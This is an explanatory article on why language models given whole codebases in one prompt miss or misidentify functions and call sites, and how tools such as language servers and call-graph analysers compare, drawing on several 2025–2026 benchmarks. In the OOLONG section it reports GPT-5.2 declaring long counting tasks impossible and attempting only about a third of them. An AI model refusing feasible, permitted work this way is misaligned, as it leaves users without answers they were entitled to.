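# Why language models prompted alone fail on large codebases, and what verified program facts from tools change

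## Code, context windows and tool calls: the background

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and continue it. Source code is text too, so programmers use these models to explain programs, look for defects and write changes. In raw prompting, the simplest approach, a programmer puts a question and some code into a prompt, calls the model once and takes whatever answer comes back. The model has no tools and receives no other files. This usually works well for a program of a few hundred lines. It works less well for a large repository (the collection of files that makes up a software project), because the code may be too long for one prompt or the answer may depend on links among dozens of files. The model then tends to leave out items that belong in the answer or replace the right name with a plausible wrong one, and sometimes it returns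 nothing usable.

Older software can answer some of the same questions by calculation. A compiler has to work out which function each call in a program runs before it can translate the program, and most code editors can list every place that uses a given function. The output of such a tool is a verified program fact in the sense that a fixed procedure computed it from the code, so it is only as reliable as that procedure. Several projects now connect language models to these tools. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, surveyed the projects and papers that recommend this for efficiency and found that nearly all claimed it reduces the amount of text a model must read, but almost none had measured the reduction.

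### Tokens and context windows

Models process text in tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a single character such as z or a whole word such as cat, and long words split into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token for the company's Gemini models. The ratio for code is similar. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Stratum*, measured 4.17 bytes per token over six open-source repositories (in most code, one byte is one character), and Mishra (2026), in *Correctness-Aware Repository Filtering Under Maximum Effective Context Window Constraints*, measured four bytes per token across 2,688 text files. Both studies used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so their agreement doesn't show that the ratio holds for other tokenizers, which give different counts. In *Claude Token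 Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison found that one long prompt came to 5,039 tokens with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,335 with Opus 4.7, or 1.46 times as many.

Converting lines of code to tokens is even less exact. Google's *Long context* equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines of 80 characters, or 20 tokens a line. But 80 characters is a customary maximum, and real files contain many short and blank lines. If a project's lines average 40 characters, each takes about 10 tokens, and a million tokens hold 100,000 lines. A range of 10 to 20 tokens per line is good enough for most purposes.

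The context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in and produce in one call. The question, the code, earlier turns of the conversation and the answer all share this space, as Anthropic's *Context windows* explains, and so does any reasoning the model writes before it answers. Early models had windows of about 8,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, gives the same limits for the version that followed in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of one million tokens for a model released in September 2026.

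Sehgal and colleagues counted the tokens in six well-known projects, including documentation and configuration files. The last column below shows each count divided by GPT-6 Astra's input limit.

| Repository | What it is | Tokens | Multiple of a 922,000-token input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | web framework | 6.2 million | 6.7 |
| scikit-learn | machine-learning library | 4.8 million | 5.2 |
| Redis | database | 4.7 million | 5.1 |
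| Vue core | framework for web interfaces | 1.5 million | 1.6 |
| Flask | small web framework | 0.27 million | 0.3 |
| requests | library for web requests | 0.15 million | 0.2 |

Django would not fit even without its documentation, since its Python code alone comes to roughly 4.2 million tokens by the figures in the same study. Flask would still take up less than half of the limit with a tokenizer that produced 1.46 times as many tokens.

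Famous open-source projects are larger than most software. In *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of 4,225 industrial repositories, the median repository has 14,157 lines. At 10 to 20 tokens a line, that is roughly 140,000 to 280,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current context window. But 320 of the repositories, or 7.6 percent, have more than 500,000 lines, and each of those needs at least five to ten windows.

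Even when the code fits in the window, pasting all of it has drawbacks. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-6 Astra on prompts above 272,000 tokens, so one full prompt costs about $18 before any output. A model may also do a given task reliably only up to some length well short of the window, called its usable context for that task. And most tasks need little of the code. Sehgal and colleagues examined 752 recorded bug fixes in Django, Flask and scikit-learn, and found that the median fix edited two files. Those files, together with every file that they import or that imports them, made up between 2.7 and 9.9 percent of the project's Python code. For Django that is about 115,000 tokens. Imports are only a rough guide to what a programmer needs to know, since they leave out configuration and documentation, but the figures suggest that the code for a typical fix would fit in a window if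 something could select it.

### Symbols, references and call graphs

Picking out the relevant code means following names from file to file. A symbol is a named thing in a program, such as a function, a class or a variable. Its definition is the place that creates it, and a reference is a place that uses it. A reference that runs a function is a call site of that function. The four short Python files below, from an imaginary shop, contain two different functions with the same name.

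```python
# billing.py
def total(items):
    return sum(i.price for i in items)

# stats.py
def total(rows):
    return len(rows)

# checkout.py
from billing import total

def pay(cart):
    # charge the total to the card
    return total(cart)

# dashboard.py
from stats import total

def show(rows):
    return total(rows)
```

The `total` function in `billing.py` adds up prices, and the one in `stats.py` counts rows. Suppose a programmer wants to change the `total` in `billing.py` and needs to know what depends on it. The right answer is a single call site, the last line of `checkout.py`. The import line at the top of that file also refers to the function but doesn't call it.

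A call graph records which functions call which others. For this program it has two links, not counting calls to Python's built-in `sum` and `len`: one from `pay` to the `total` in `billing.py` and one from `show` to the `total` in `stats.py`. Call graphs of real projects have thousands of links, and answering a question such as "what could break if this function changes?" may require following several in a row.

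Text search finds strings of characters without interpreting them. Searching these files for `total` with grep, the standard text search program, returns seven lines: two definitions, two imports, two calls and the comment about the card. Searching for `total(` returns only the definitions and the calls. Neither search shows which function each call uses, because the calls in `checkout.py` and `dashboard.py` look alike. That depends on the import at the top of each file, so whoever reads the search results has to open the files and match each call to its import.

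A language server parses code, uses rules to work out which definition each name refers to, and answers queries such as "find all references to this symbol". Code editors have used language servers for years to let programmers jump from a call to its definition. A query for references to the `total` in `billing.py` would return the import and the call in `checkout.py` and nothing from `dashboard.py`. Resolving names this way is a form of static analysis, which computes properties of a program from its source code without running it.

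### How a tool call works

A model produces text and cannot search a folder by itself. To give it that ability, a programmer writes an application that runs tools on the model's behalf, in the manner that Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out. With the question "which functions call the `total` in `billing.py`?", the process runs like this:

1. The application sends the model the question, together with a list of the available tools and the form of input that each one accepts.
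2. The model writes a structured request in place of an answer. For Anthropic's models the request has three fields, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes: an identifier, the name of the tool and the input. Here the tool might be grep and the input `total(`. The model then stops.
3. The application runs grep, which finds four lines.
4. The application calls the model again. This time the text contains the original question, the model's request and the four lines, with the identifier that ties them to the request.
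5. The model continues from this longer text. It may request another tool, for instance one that opens `checkout.py`, where the import settles the matter. Or it may answer that `pay` calls the function.

The application repeats the last four steps as long as the model keeps requesting tools. A model that runs in such a loop is called an agent.

The model receives only a description of each tool and the text of each result, so a wrong or incomplete result arrives in the same form as a right one. Each new call to the model also includes everything that came before it. An agent that makes twenty searches that each return 5,000 tokens has put 100,000 tokens into its context window, much of it probably irrelevant to the question.

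### Raw prompting, text search and program analysis

Experiments on models and large codebases use three setups. In raw prompting, the model gets one call and whatever code fits in the prompt. A text-search agent can repeatedly search the repository for strings, list its folders and open files. An analysis-tool agent can also query tools that interpret code, such as a language server or a program that builds call graphs.

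*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI explore repositories with text search. Editor assistants such as Cursor rely more on an index. Their software splits the repository into chunks beforehand, turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. The index can find a relevant passage that shares no words with the question, but it does not work out which `total` a call refers to. It supplies text, as grep does, so an agent that uses an index is still a text-search agent.

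A text-search agent differs greatly from raw prompting. It can reach code that was never in the prompt, it can take many steps and correct a bad first guess, and it usually uses more tokens. Adding a language server to that agent changes much less. If raw prompting solved 30 tasks out of 100, a text-search agent 60, and an analysis-tool agent 63, an experiment comparing only the first and last would show a gain of 33 tasks. A careless reader would credit the whole gain to program analysis, although 30 of those tasks needed only the ability to search and read files.

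Xu's experiment kept the model, tasks and instructions the same and varied only the tools. Claude Opus 4.8 had to name the files that needed changing for six bug reports from the requests library. It succeeded in every run with grep and no language server, and in every run with a language server and no grep, though the language server runs used about 6 percent more tokens per success. Without the grep runs for comparison, the language server's perfect score would have looked like evidence for language servers. The test was small and did not cover harder searches, since most of the bug reports named the function at fault, which makes it easy to find with grep.

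Text search does not always improve on raw prompting, either. Sehgal and colleagues gave Claude Haiku, a small model, the symptoms of eight real bugs in requests and Flask and asked for the file that caused each one. With the whole repository in a single prompt, the model named the right file in 14 of 16 trials. With keyword search tools, it did so in 6 of 24 and typically used up its allowance of 16 rounds. The whole-repository prompt was possible because these are two of the smallest repositories in the table above; Django would not fit. A text-search agent that keeps running out of rounds is a poor baseline, because almost any tool a researcher adds to it will look better than it is.

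### Precision, recall and F1

Many of the experiments require a list, such as all call sites of a function, and measure its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the listed items that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct items that are listed. Suppose a function has 20 call sites, and a model lists 15 places, of which 12 are correct. The three wrong places reduce precision to 12/15, or 0.80, and the eight missed call sites reduce recall to 12/20, or 0.60.

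F1 combines the two into one score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 here is 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / 1.40, or about 0.69. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, which keeps a very short answer from scoring well. A model that listed only one of the 20 correct call sites would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.05. Its F1 would be about 0.10, while the ordinary average would be about 0.53.

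F1 weights precision and recall equally, but programmers often do not. Someone renaming a function can quickly discard three false entries, while any of the eight missing call sites may break the program. Two answers with the same F1 can therefore differ a good deal in usefulness, so precision and recall are worth reporting separately.

All three numbers also depend on a list of the true call sites, which someone has to produce for a real project. Xu took the list from pyright, a tool that checks Python code and resolves names in it, after an earlier tool missed too many references. Agents with a language server also got their reference results from pyright. If pyright wrongly reported a call site, the list contained the same mistake, and these agents got credit for repeating it.

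## Why code that fits in the context window is still handled badly

One simple way to use a million-token context window is to paste a whole codebase into the prompt and ask questions about it. This assumes that the code fits, that the model finds the parts that matter for the question, and that it then answers correctly.

The first premise holds for most software, since the median repository in *CIDR* fits easily in a current window. The second premise holds for some questions but fails for others, even when the input is far shorter than the window. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes failing to retrieve code from failing to use code that is already in the prompt. Pasting in the whole project removes only the retrieval failures. Tests of the second premise usually involve the third as well, because most benchmarks record only the final answer, so a model that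 missed the relevant passage can't be distinguished from one that misread it.

### Usable context

A model's usable context is the input length up to which it does a particular task reliably. To measure it, a researcher picks a task and a minimum score that counts as reliable, tests the model on longer and longer inputs, and records the last length before the score falls below the minimum. The result applies only to that model, task and minimum score, so a claim such as "this model can really use 200,000 tokens" means little unless it names the task.

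Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) make the same point in *Recursive Language Models*. They sort tasks by how the amount of input the answer depends on changes as the total input grows.

In a constant task, the answer depends on a fixed amount of text, however long the input is. "Which file defines the login function?" is a constant task because the definition sits in one place, whatever the project's size. A linear task needs a judgement about nearly every part of the input. For "How many functions in this project write to the database?", doubling the code doubles the number of judgements. A quadratic task requires comparing the parts with each other. To answer "Which pairs of functions do the same job?", a reader has to consider n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n functions, or 499,500 for 1,000 functions and 1,999,000 for 2,000.

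Zhang and his co-authors ran GPT-5, which accepts 272,000 tokens of input, on one task of each kind.

| Required reading | Task | Input length | GPT-5's score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | find one planted phrase or number in unrelated text | 8,000 tokens upwards | stays high as the input grows |
| Linear | label the entries in a long list and report totals | 131,000 tokens | 44.0 |
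| Quadratic | the same kind of list, with questions about pairs of entries | 32,000 tokens | 0.1 |

The worst score, 0.1, came from the quadratic task, although its input filled only about an eighth of the window. That test had only 20 questions, but bad luck is unlikely to explain a score that low.

Many kinds of questions about code take nearly constant work in some cases and work that grows with the project in others. Finding every call site of a function is nearly constant work if the function has two callers. For a logging function that the whole project uses, the work grows because the number of call sites grows with the project.

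### Counting over a long list: the OOLONG benchmark

The linear task in that table comes from the benchmark *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt in its synthetic half is a long list of short texts, such as phone messages that are either spam or not, or headlines on one of four topics. Each entry has a date and a user number but no label. The model has to work out the labels and then answer a question about the whole list: which label is most common, how many entries with a given label certain users wrote, or whether a label became more frequent after some date. A numerical answer that is off by one earns 0.75 of a point, and an answer off by two earns 0.56.

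Labelling a single entry is easy. Bertsch and colleagues threw out every entry that two modest models both got wrong, which removed less than one percent of each dataset. The difficulty comes from length, and the scores fall steadily with it:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
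| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

GPT-5's usable context for this task is 32,000 tokens if the minimum acceptable score is 75, and 64,000 tokens, where it scored 61.2, if the minimum is 50. For finding the planted phrase, its usable context is most of its window.

Most of the decline comes from keeping track of many items at once, rather than from labelling errors that accumulate in longer lists. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by writing the correct label next to each entry, so the models only had to find the relevant entries and add them up. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points across four models, and the gain was no larger for long lists than for short ones.

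Some of the failures come from models not answering. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro used up its reasoning allowance and returned nothing on 45 percent of the questions. GPT-5.2 often described the task as impossible. It attempted only 32 percent of the questions at that length and got 52.8 percent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 percent and got 44.5 percent right. The newer model's lower overall score comes more from refusals than from miscounting, and it might have done much better if it had attempted more questions.

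Letting the model search the text did not help on the benchmark's other half, which asks about dice rolls and spells in transcripts of a role-playing game. GPT-5 with a search tool, code execution and up to five steps scored 16 to 18 points lower than GPT-5 with the whole transcript in its prompt. Search suits constant tasks, but here the answer was spread over dozens of places. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that a program could in theory solve the synthetic half by feeding the model one entry at a time and doing the counting itself. Recursive language models, the subject of Zhang's paper, write programs of roughly that kind.

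### Two code benchmarks from 2025

OOLONG contains no code, but results from two 2025 benchmarks that tested models on long stretches of real Python projects follow a similar pattern, with complications.

*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) contains two kinds of task at six prompt lengths, from 32,000 to a million tokens. The first consists of 443 multiple-choice questions about how a project behaves, which GPT-4 drafted from GitHub discussions. The prompt for these contains the full repository. The second consists of 600 bug fixes, 100 at each length, in which the model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. The prompt for these contains the files that the real fix changed, plus randomly chosen files from the same project to reach the required length.

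Longer input did little harm to accuracy on the questions. GPT-4.1 answered 73 percent correctly at 32,000 tokens and 80 percent at a million, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 75 to 70 percent. The exception among the models that accept a million tokens was the small Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from 70 percent at 512,000 tokens to 40 percent at a million.

Bug fixing declined more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 29 percent of the bugs at 32,000 tokens, 15 percent at 128,000 and 3 percent at 256,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 23 percent at 32,000 tokens and 24 percent at 256,000, but only 7 percent at a million. GPT-4.1 fixed 1 or 2 percent at every length, so length does not explain its failures. Each length has its own set of bugs from partly different projects, so some of any drop may come from harder bugs.

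In *LONGCODEU*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well models understand code separately from how well they write it. The benchmark has eight tasks of about 500 examples each, drawn from 116 Python projects created after June 2024, so the code was probably not in the training data of most of the nine models they tested. They concluded that performance drops sharply beyond 32,000 tokens and that models have the most difficulty with relations between functions.

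The scores behind that summary vary a lot by task, and GPT-4o's fit the distinction between constant and linear tasks well. All figures here are recall scores out of 100.

| What GPT-4o had to do | Under 8,000 tokens | 64,000 to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Return the one function that fits a description | 80.5 | 81.8 |
| Find the functions that one given function calls | 65.4 | 74.6 |
| List the name of every function in the code | 85.4 | 31.4 |
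| Find the functions most similar to a given one | 72.5 | 34.4 |

The first two tasks depend on a few places in the code, and GPT-4o did them about as well in long inputs as in short ones. The last two require going through all the code, and its scores on them fell by more than half in long inputs. The third task also needs a longer answer when there is more code, so part of the fall may come from writing long lists. Weaker models also scored lower in long inputs on tasks that depend on only a few places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for finding called functions fell from 68.1 to 10.0.

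A developer's own tests can leave out the tasks that a model handles badly on long inputs. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes a test in which the model had to repeat one simple function inserted into a large repository, and it succeeded at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. But when Li and colleagues asked a 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder for functions similar to a given one, its score fell from 52.8 on the shortest inputs to 11.9 on the longest.

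### Every needed file in a 64,000-token prompt

*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model fixes bugs when its prompt contains all the code it needs. It uses 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. People have checked that these issues are solvable, and each comes with tests that decide whether a fix works. For each issue, the researchers built a 64,000-token prompt from pieces of the project's code selected by keyword matching. To make sure the needed code was included, they added the files that the real fix had changed. The model had one attempt to write a patch, a text file listing the lines to remove and add.

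Given a single prompt per issue, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B fixed 7 percent of 100 issues and GPT-5-nano fixed none. Many of the patches had wrong line numbers or named files that did not exist. On the same issues, GPT-5-nano fixed 31 percent when it worked as an agent, running commands and reading and editing files step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 30.3 percent as an agent, and Qwen3-32B fixed 15.2 percent. The agents' whole conversations generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, less than half the length of the single prompts.

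Raju and colleagues conclude that fixing bugs from a long prompt in one step exceeds what current models can do, and they contrast the models' nominal context length with their usable capacity. Their experiment shows only that having the right files in the prompt was not enough for two small models. It doesn't show that length was the reason, because the agent setup differed from the single prompt in three ways: it used shorter inputs, allowed many attempts, and did not require the model to write a correctly numbered patch from memory. The study has no run with single prompts of, say, 10,000 tokens, which would have separated the effect of length from the other two differences. That matters because some models fail to write one-shot patches at any length. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 1 percent at 32,000 tokens in LongCodeBench. GPT-5-nano is also the only model that was tested with both the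 agent setup and the single prompt.

The study's figures on agent runs are similarly ambiguous. Failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones, which could mean that a growing context confuses the model or simply that harder bugs take more steps. Raju and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity but don't resolve it.

### Questions without answer options

LongCodeBench's steady scores on multiple-choice questions seem to support the second premise. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) checked how much those scores depended on the form of the test. They reused the Python questions and added new ones about Java and about COBOL, an old language that still runs important systems in finance, healthcare and government. They then varied the test in four ways, by shuffling the answer options, removing the options, moving the relevant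 code around the prompt, and inserting irrelevant code.

Shuffling the answer options made little difference. The study that shuffled them reports a substantial drop in its abstract, but its Python scores are close to those Rando and colleagues had published for the same models. GPT-4o scored two to four points lower with shuffled options, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored two to eight points higher.

Removing the answer options mattered far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 80.5 percent of the Python questions with options at 32,000 tokens and 42.5 percent without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.0 to 53.1 percent, and from 98.4 to 62.3 percent on a public COBOL program that calculates Medicare payments. The gap was usually smaller in Java, where GPT-4o scored 81.6 percent with options and 77.2 percent without. Some of the drop is expected, because guessing among four options scores about 25 percent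 on average, and a second model graded the free answers, perhaps too strictly in places. Still, a programmer who asks about unfamiliar code doesn't have four candidate answers to choose from, so the lower figures are the better guide to practice.

Longer prompts lowered scores less than the change of format did. Without answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.1 percent on Python at 32,000 tokens and 44.7 percent at 512,000. Its low score on the shorter prompts suggests that much of the difficulty is in explaining code of any length, which is discussed under the third premise.

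### What causes the losses

Where the relevant code sits in the prompt affects how accurately many models answer questions about it. Maharaj and colleagues placed that code at the start, middle or end of a prompt full of unrelated code and tested five open-weight models. The models usually did best with the code at the end. The effect was largest for Granite-4-8B, a small IBM model, on COBOL questions without answer options at 128,000 tokens. It answered 20 percent correctly with the code at the start, 32 percent with it in the middle and 69 percent with it at the end. For Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, the figures were 40, 47 and 60 percent. Position made little difference for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which scored 69, 65 and 71 percent.

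*General Decision Models* (2026) tested two recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on prompts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Both were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle. This result agrees with the previous finding that models use text near the end well, but differs on text near the start. Maharaj and colleagues attribute position effects to attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. That is plausible, but they measured answers, not attention, so it remains a conjecture.

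Irrelevant text by itself seems to do little damage. When Maharaj and colleagues inserted a piece of irrelevant code, Llama-3.1-405B answered 76 to 78 percent of the Java questions at 128,000 tokens, compared with 76 percent without the insertion. Their paper describes models as highly sensitive to irrelevant information, but most of its results don't support that. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) reports a pilot that put up to 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose before arithmetic problems. The failure rate of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, stayed within four points, which suggests that length alone isn't the cause.

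Text that resembles the right answer is a more likely cause, though the evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues read GPT-4o's answers about related functions and found that it often picked functions with a similar structure or overlapping names that did something different, or even the opposite. They print two examples and give no count. The irrelevant code in the robustness study was easy to ignore because it shared nothing with the answer. In a real project, the distractor is more often like the second `total` function, in `stats.py`, which looks the same at the call site. *GraphNIAH* (2026) varied the kind of filler text around the facts that a model had to connect, including essays, Wikipedia articles and code, and found no clear effect on three models. But this tested the filler's genre, not its resemblance to the answer.

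Researchers also haven't settled why models lose track of many items. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that on short inputs a model has room to write out a label for each entry before it counts, but on long inputs it runs out of room and falls back on a rougher method. This fits their finding that a higher reasoning setting helped GPT-5-nano only on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens. *LEAPS* (2026), a test of 30 models, found that models often did worse after the later stage of training, which teaches them to reason and follow instructions, than before it. The paper infers that this training can damage other long-context abilities. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

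### How far the 2026 models have closed the gap

Finding a few passages in a very long text is close to solved in the best model. OpenAI's eight-needle test hides eight near-identical items, such as poems on the same topic, in a long conversation and asks for a particular one, such as the second. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 percent on inputs of 512,000 to a million. This was hard a few months earlier. The vendor blog CodingFleet, a weaker source, lists scores at a million tokens of 74.0 percent for GPT-5.5, 32.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 26.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also reports that Opus 4.7 scored 89 percent when finding a single item, which fits the idea that similar items make the task harder.

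Claude models have improved on GraphWalks, a test that is closer to reading a call graph. It fills the prompt with a list of links between nodes. One version asks which nodes point to a given node, much as a programmer might ask which functions call a given function. Another asks which nodes lie a certain number of steps away. According to Agentpedia, which takes the figures from Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 had an F1 of 97.5 out of 100 on the first version at a million tokens. On the second, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, where the earlier Opus 4.8 scored 68.1. So even a strong model follows chains of links less accurately as the prompt gets longer. GraphWalks also lists every link explicitly, while in source code the model must first work out which function each call refers to.

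For linear tasks, the published results cover slightly older models. The OOLONG leaderboard has no entry for GPT-6, the Claude 5 models or Gemini 4. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that GPT-5.4, which has a million-token window, began to lose accuracy on OOLONG at about 40,000 tokens, although it had nearly perfect scores on older search tests. *LEAPS* tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at lengths up to 512,000 tokens. Even among models with similar recall scores, it found that accuracy still falls with length on tasks that require inferring a pattern from examples or tracking changing values. GPT-6 Astra may well do better on all of these, but its eight-needle score is poor evidence for that, because GPT-5.2 also did very well on OpenAI's needle test and then scored far below GPT-5 on OOLONG.

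Beyond a certain context length, the kind of task may matter more than additional length. In *GraphNIAH*, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38 and 44 percent from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71 to 60 percent, but given the number of questions, that drop could be due to chance. Both models already missed a large share of the answers at 200,000 tokens.

Agents can do without most of the context window. *You don't need long context* (2026) capped the context of agents on long-running tasks and had them summarise their earlier work whenever they came near the cap. GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat its uncapped score at every cap. Claude Opus 4.5 improved at every cap except the tightest, 16,000 tokens, where its score fell by 1.2 percentage points.

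## Missed elements and spurious substitutions

Accuracy scores like those in the previous section measure how often models were wrong, but not what kinds of errors they made. A wrong answer about a codebase often looks much like a right one. For example, it may list functions whose names all occur in the project. Such an answer can contain two kinds of error that are hard to notice. A missed element is something that belongs in the answer but the model left out. A spurious substitution is a wrong but plausible name, file or call target that the model put in place of the right one.

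### Telling the two failures apart

Every substitution is also a miss, because the right element is missing from the answer. In the imaginary shop program, the last line of `checkout.py` calls the `total` function in `billing.py`. A model that names the `total` in `stats.py` instead has left out the right function, which lowers recall, and listed a wrong one, which lowers precision.

An extra item in an answer doesn't displace a correct one. Suppose a programmer asks which functions call the `total` function in `billing.py`, and the model answers `pay` and `show`. Only `pay` calls it, so including `show` lowers the answer's precision but not its recall.

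A correct name attached to the wrong definition counts as a substitution, and it is easy to overlook. The statement "`pay` calls `total`" is true, but the model may have matched the call to the wrong `total`. The mistake shows only when the model describes `total` as counting rows, or edits `stats.py`. A benchmark that compares bare names would mark the answer correct, so a scorer has to compare the file too.

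When the answer is a list, a substitution can look the same as an omission plus an unrelated addition. If the right answer is A, B and C and the model lists A, B and D, it may have confused C with D, or it may have overlooked C and separately added D. A question with a single answer, such as "which function does this line call?", avoids this ambiguity. Most of the studies below count missing and extra items, so their figures give only an upper limit on the number of substitutions.

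A missed element is a place that an edit should have changed but didn't. If a model renames `total` in `billing.py` but doesn't update `checkout.py`, Python reports an error as soon as it loads `checkout.py`. A spurious substitution may raise no error. If the model's edit makes `checkout.py` import `total` from `stats.py` instead, the program still runs, but it charges 3 dollars for a cart of three items, whatever they cost.

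### Why cross-references cause both failures

Models rarely misread a short function that they can see whole. They are more likely to make mistakes when the meaning of a line depends on another file, as four more files from the same shop show.

```python
# refund.py
from billing import total as order_sum

def refund(order):
    return order_sum(order.items)

# invoice.py
class Invoice:
    def amount(self):
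        return self.hours * self.rate

class FixedInvoice(Invoice):
    def amount(self):
        return self.price

# report.py
def monthly(invoices):
    return sum(i.amount() for i in invoices)

# settings.py
CACHE_TTL = 86400
```

The simplest cause is a shared name, as with the shop's two `total` functions. A large project may have dozens of functions called `get`, `run` or `save`, and the import or object type that determines which one a call runs may be thousands of lines away or outside the prompt. A language model produces likely text, so without that information it will probably name the definition that looks most typical. This fits the wrong answers Li and colleagues found in GPT-4o's output.

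Importing a function under another name tends to cause missed calls. `refund` calls the `total` in `billing.py`, but under the name `order_sum`, so a reader looking for calls to `total` will miss it unless they have noticed the import and kept track of the new name. In real projects, one file often imports a function and other files then import it from there. Venkatesh, Sunil and colleagues (2024) found in *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Type and Call* that Mistral Large, a strong open model at the time, resolved functions imported directly from another file. When the import passed through an intermediate file, the model left out real calls and listed false ones.

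Inheritance lets one line call different functions at different times. `FixedInvoice` is a kind of `Invoice` with its own version of `amount`, so which version `i.amount()` in `report.py` runs depends on the type of `i` at run time. A complete list of the functions `monthly` calls includes both versions, so a model that names only the one in `Invoice` has missed one. Someone can also add a third kind of invoice later without changing `report.py`.

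Sometimes a request shares no words with the relevant code. The cause of the complaint "customers still see yesterday's prices after we change them" may be `CACHE_TTL` in `settings.py`, which makes the shop keep stored copies of its pages for 86,400 seconds (one day). Searching for words from the complaint will not find that file. A plausible guess is useful here, because a model that knows how online shops usually work can still find the setting.

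A mistake early in a chain spreads to everything after it. If a model matches the call in `pay` to the wrong `total` and then lists what that function calls, every later entry comes from the wrong branch and the correct branch is missing. One substitution then shows up in the scores as many missed and many extra items.

### How small miss rates compound

Suppose a function has 20 call sites and a model finds each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. Its recall of 0.95 looks good, and on average it misses only one call site, but nearly two thirds of its lists are incomplete. Anyone who relies on an incomplete list to change the function's arguments will leave a broken call behind.

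| Chance of finding each call site | All of 5 | All of 20 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To list all 20 call sites 95 percent of the time, the model would have to find each one about 99.7 percent of the time.

Misses are probably not independent, because a model that overlooks one call made under another name is likely to overlook others like it. Suppose the model finds each call site with probability 0.99 for nine functions in ten, and with probability 0.59 for the tenth, which other code calls mostly through inheritance. The average is still 0.95, but the model now produces a complete list about 74 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent if misses were independent. For the tenth function, it misses about eight of the 20 call sites and almost never gives a complete list.

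Misses can also concentrate on one awkward call site. A model that always finds the same 19 of the 20 call sites has a recall of 0.95 but never produces a complete list. With an average recall of 0.95, the share of complete lists can be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent, so a benchmark has to report that share separately.

Whether it helps to ask again also depends on how correlated the misses are. If two runs missed call sites independently, merging their lists would raise the chance of finding each one from 95 to 99.75 percent, and the chance of a complete list to 95 percent. If the model misses the same calls every time, the second run adds nothing.

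### Call graphs that models build without tools

Researchers have measured both failures by giving models a program, asking for its call graph and comparing the result with a reference. Venkatesh and colleagues did this with 24 models from the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large. They used 126 tiny Python programs and 126 tiny JavaScript programs, each written to exercise one feature of the language. The longest prompt in the study was 1,287 tokens, so length can't explain the errors.

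The conventional analysers run on the same programs included PyCG, which builds call graphs for Python by tracking which functions each variable can refer to, and Jelly and TAJS, which do similar work for JavaScript.

| Language | Model or analyser | Programs with no spurious call (of 126) | Programs with no missed call (of 126) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | PyCG | 107 | 110 |
| Python | Mistral Large | 76 | 79 |
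| Python | GPT-4o | 63 | 75 |
| Python | Gemma 2 9B | 120 | 4 |
| JavaScript | Jelly | 49 | 85 |
| JavaScript | Mistral Large | 51 | 54 |
| JavaScript | GPT-4o | 44 | 64 |
| JavaScript | TAJS | 119 | 14 |

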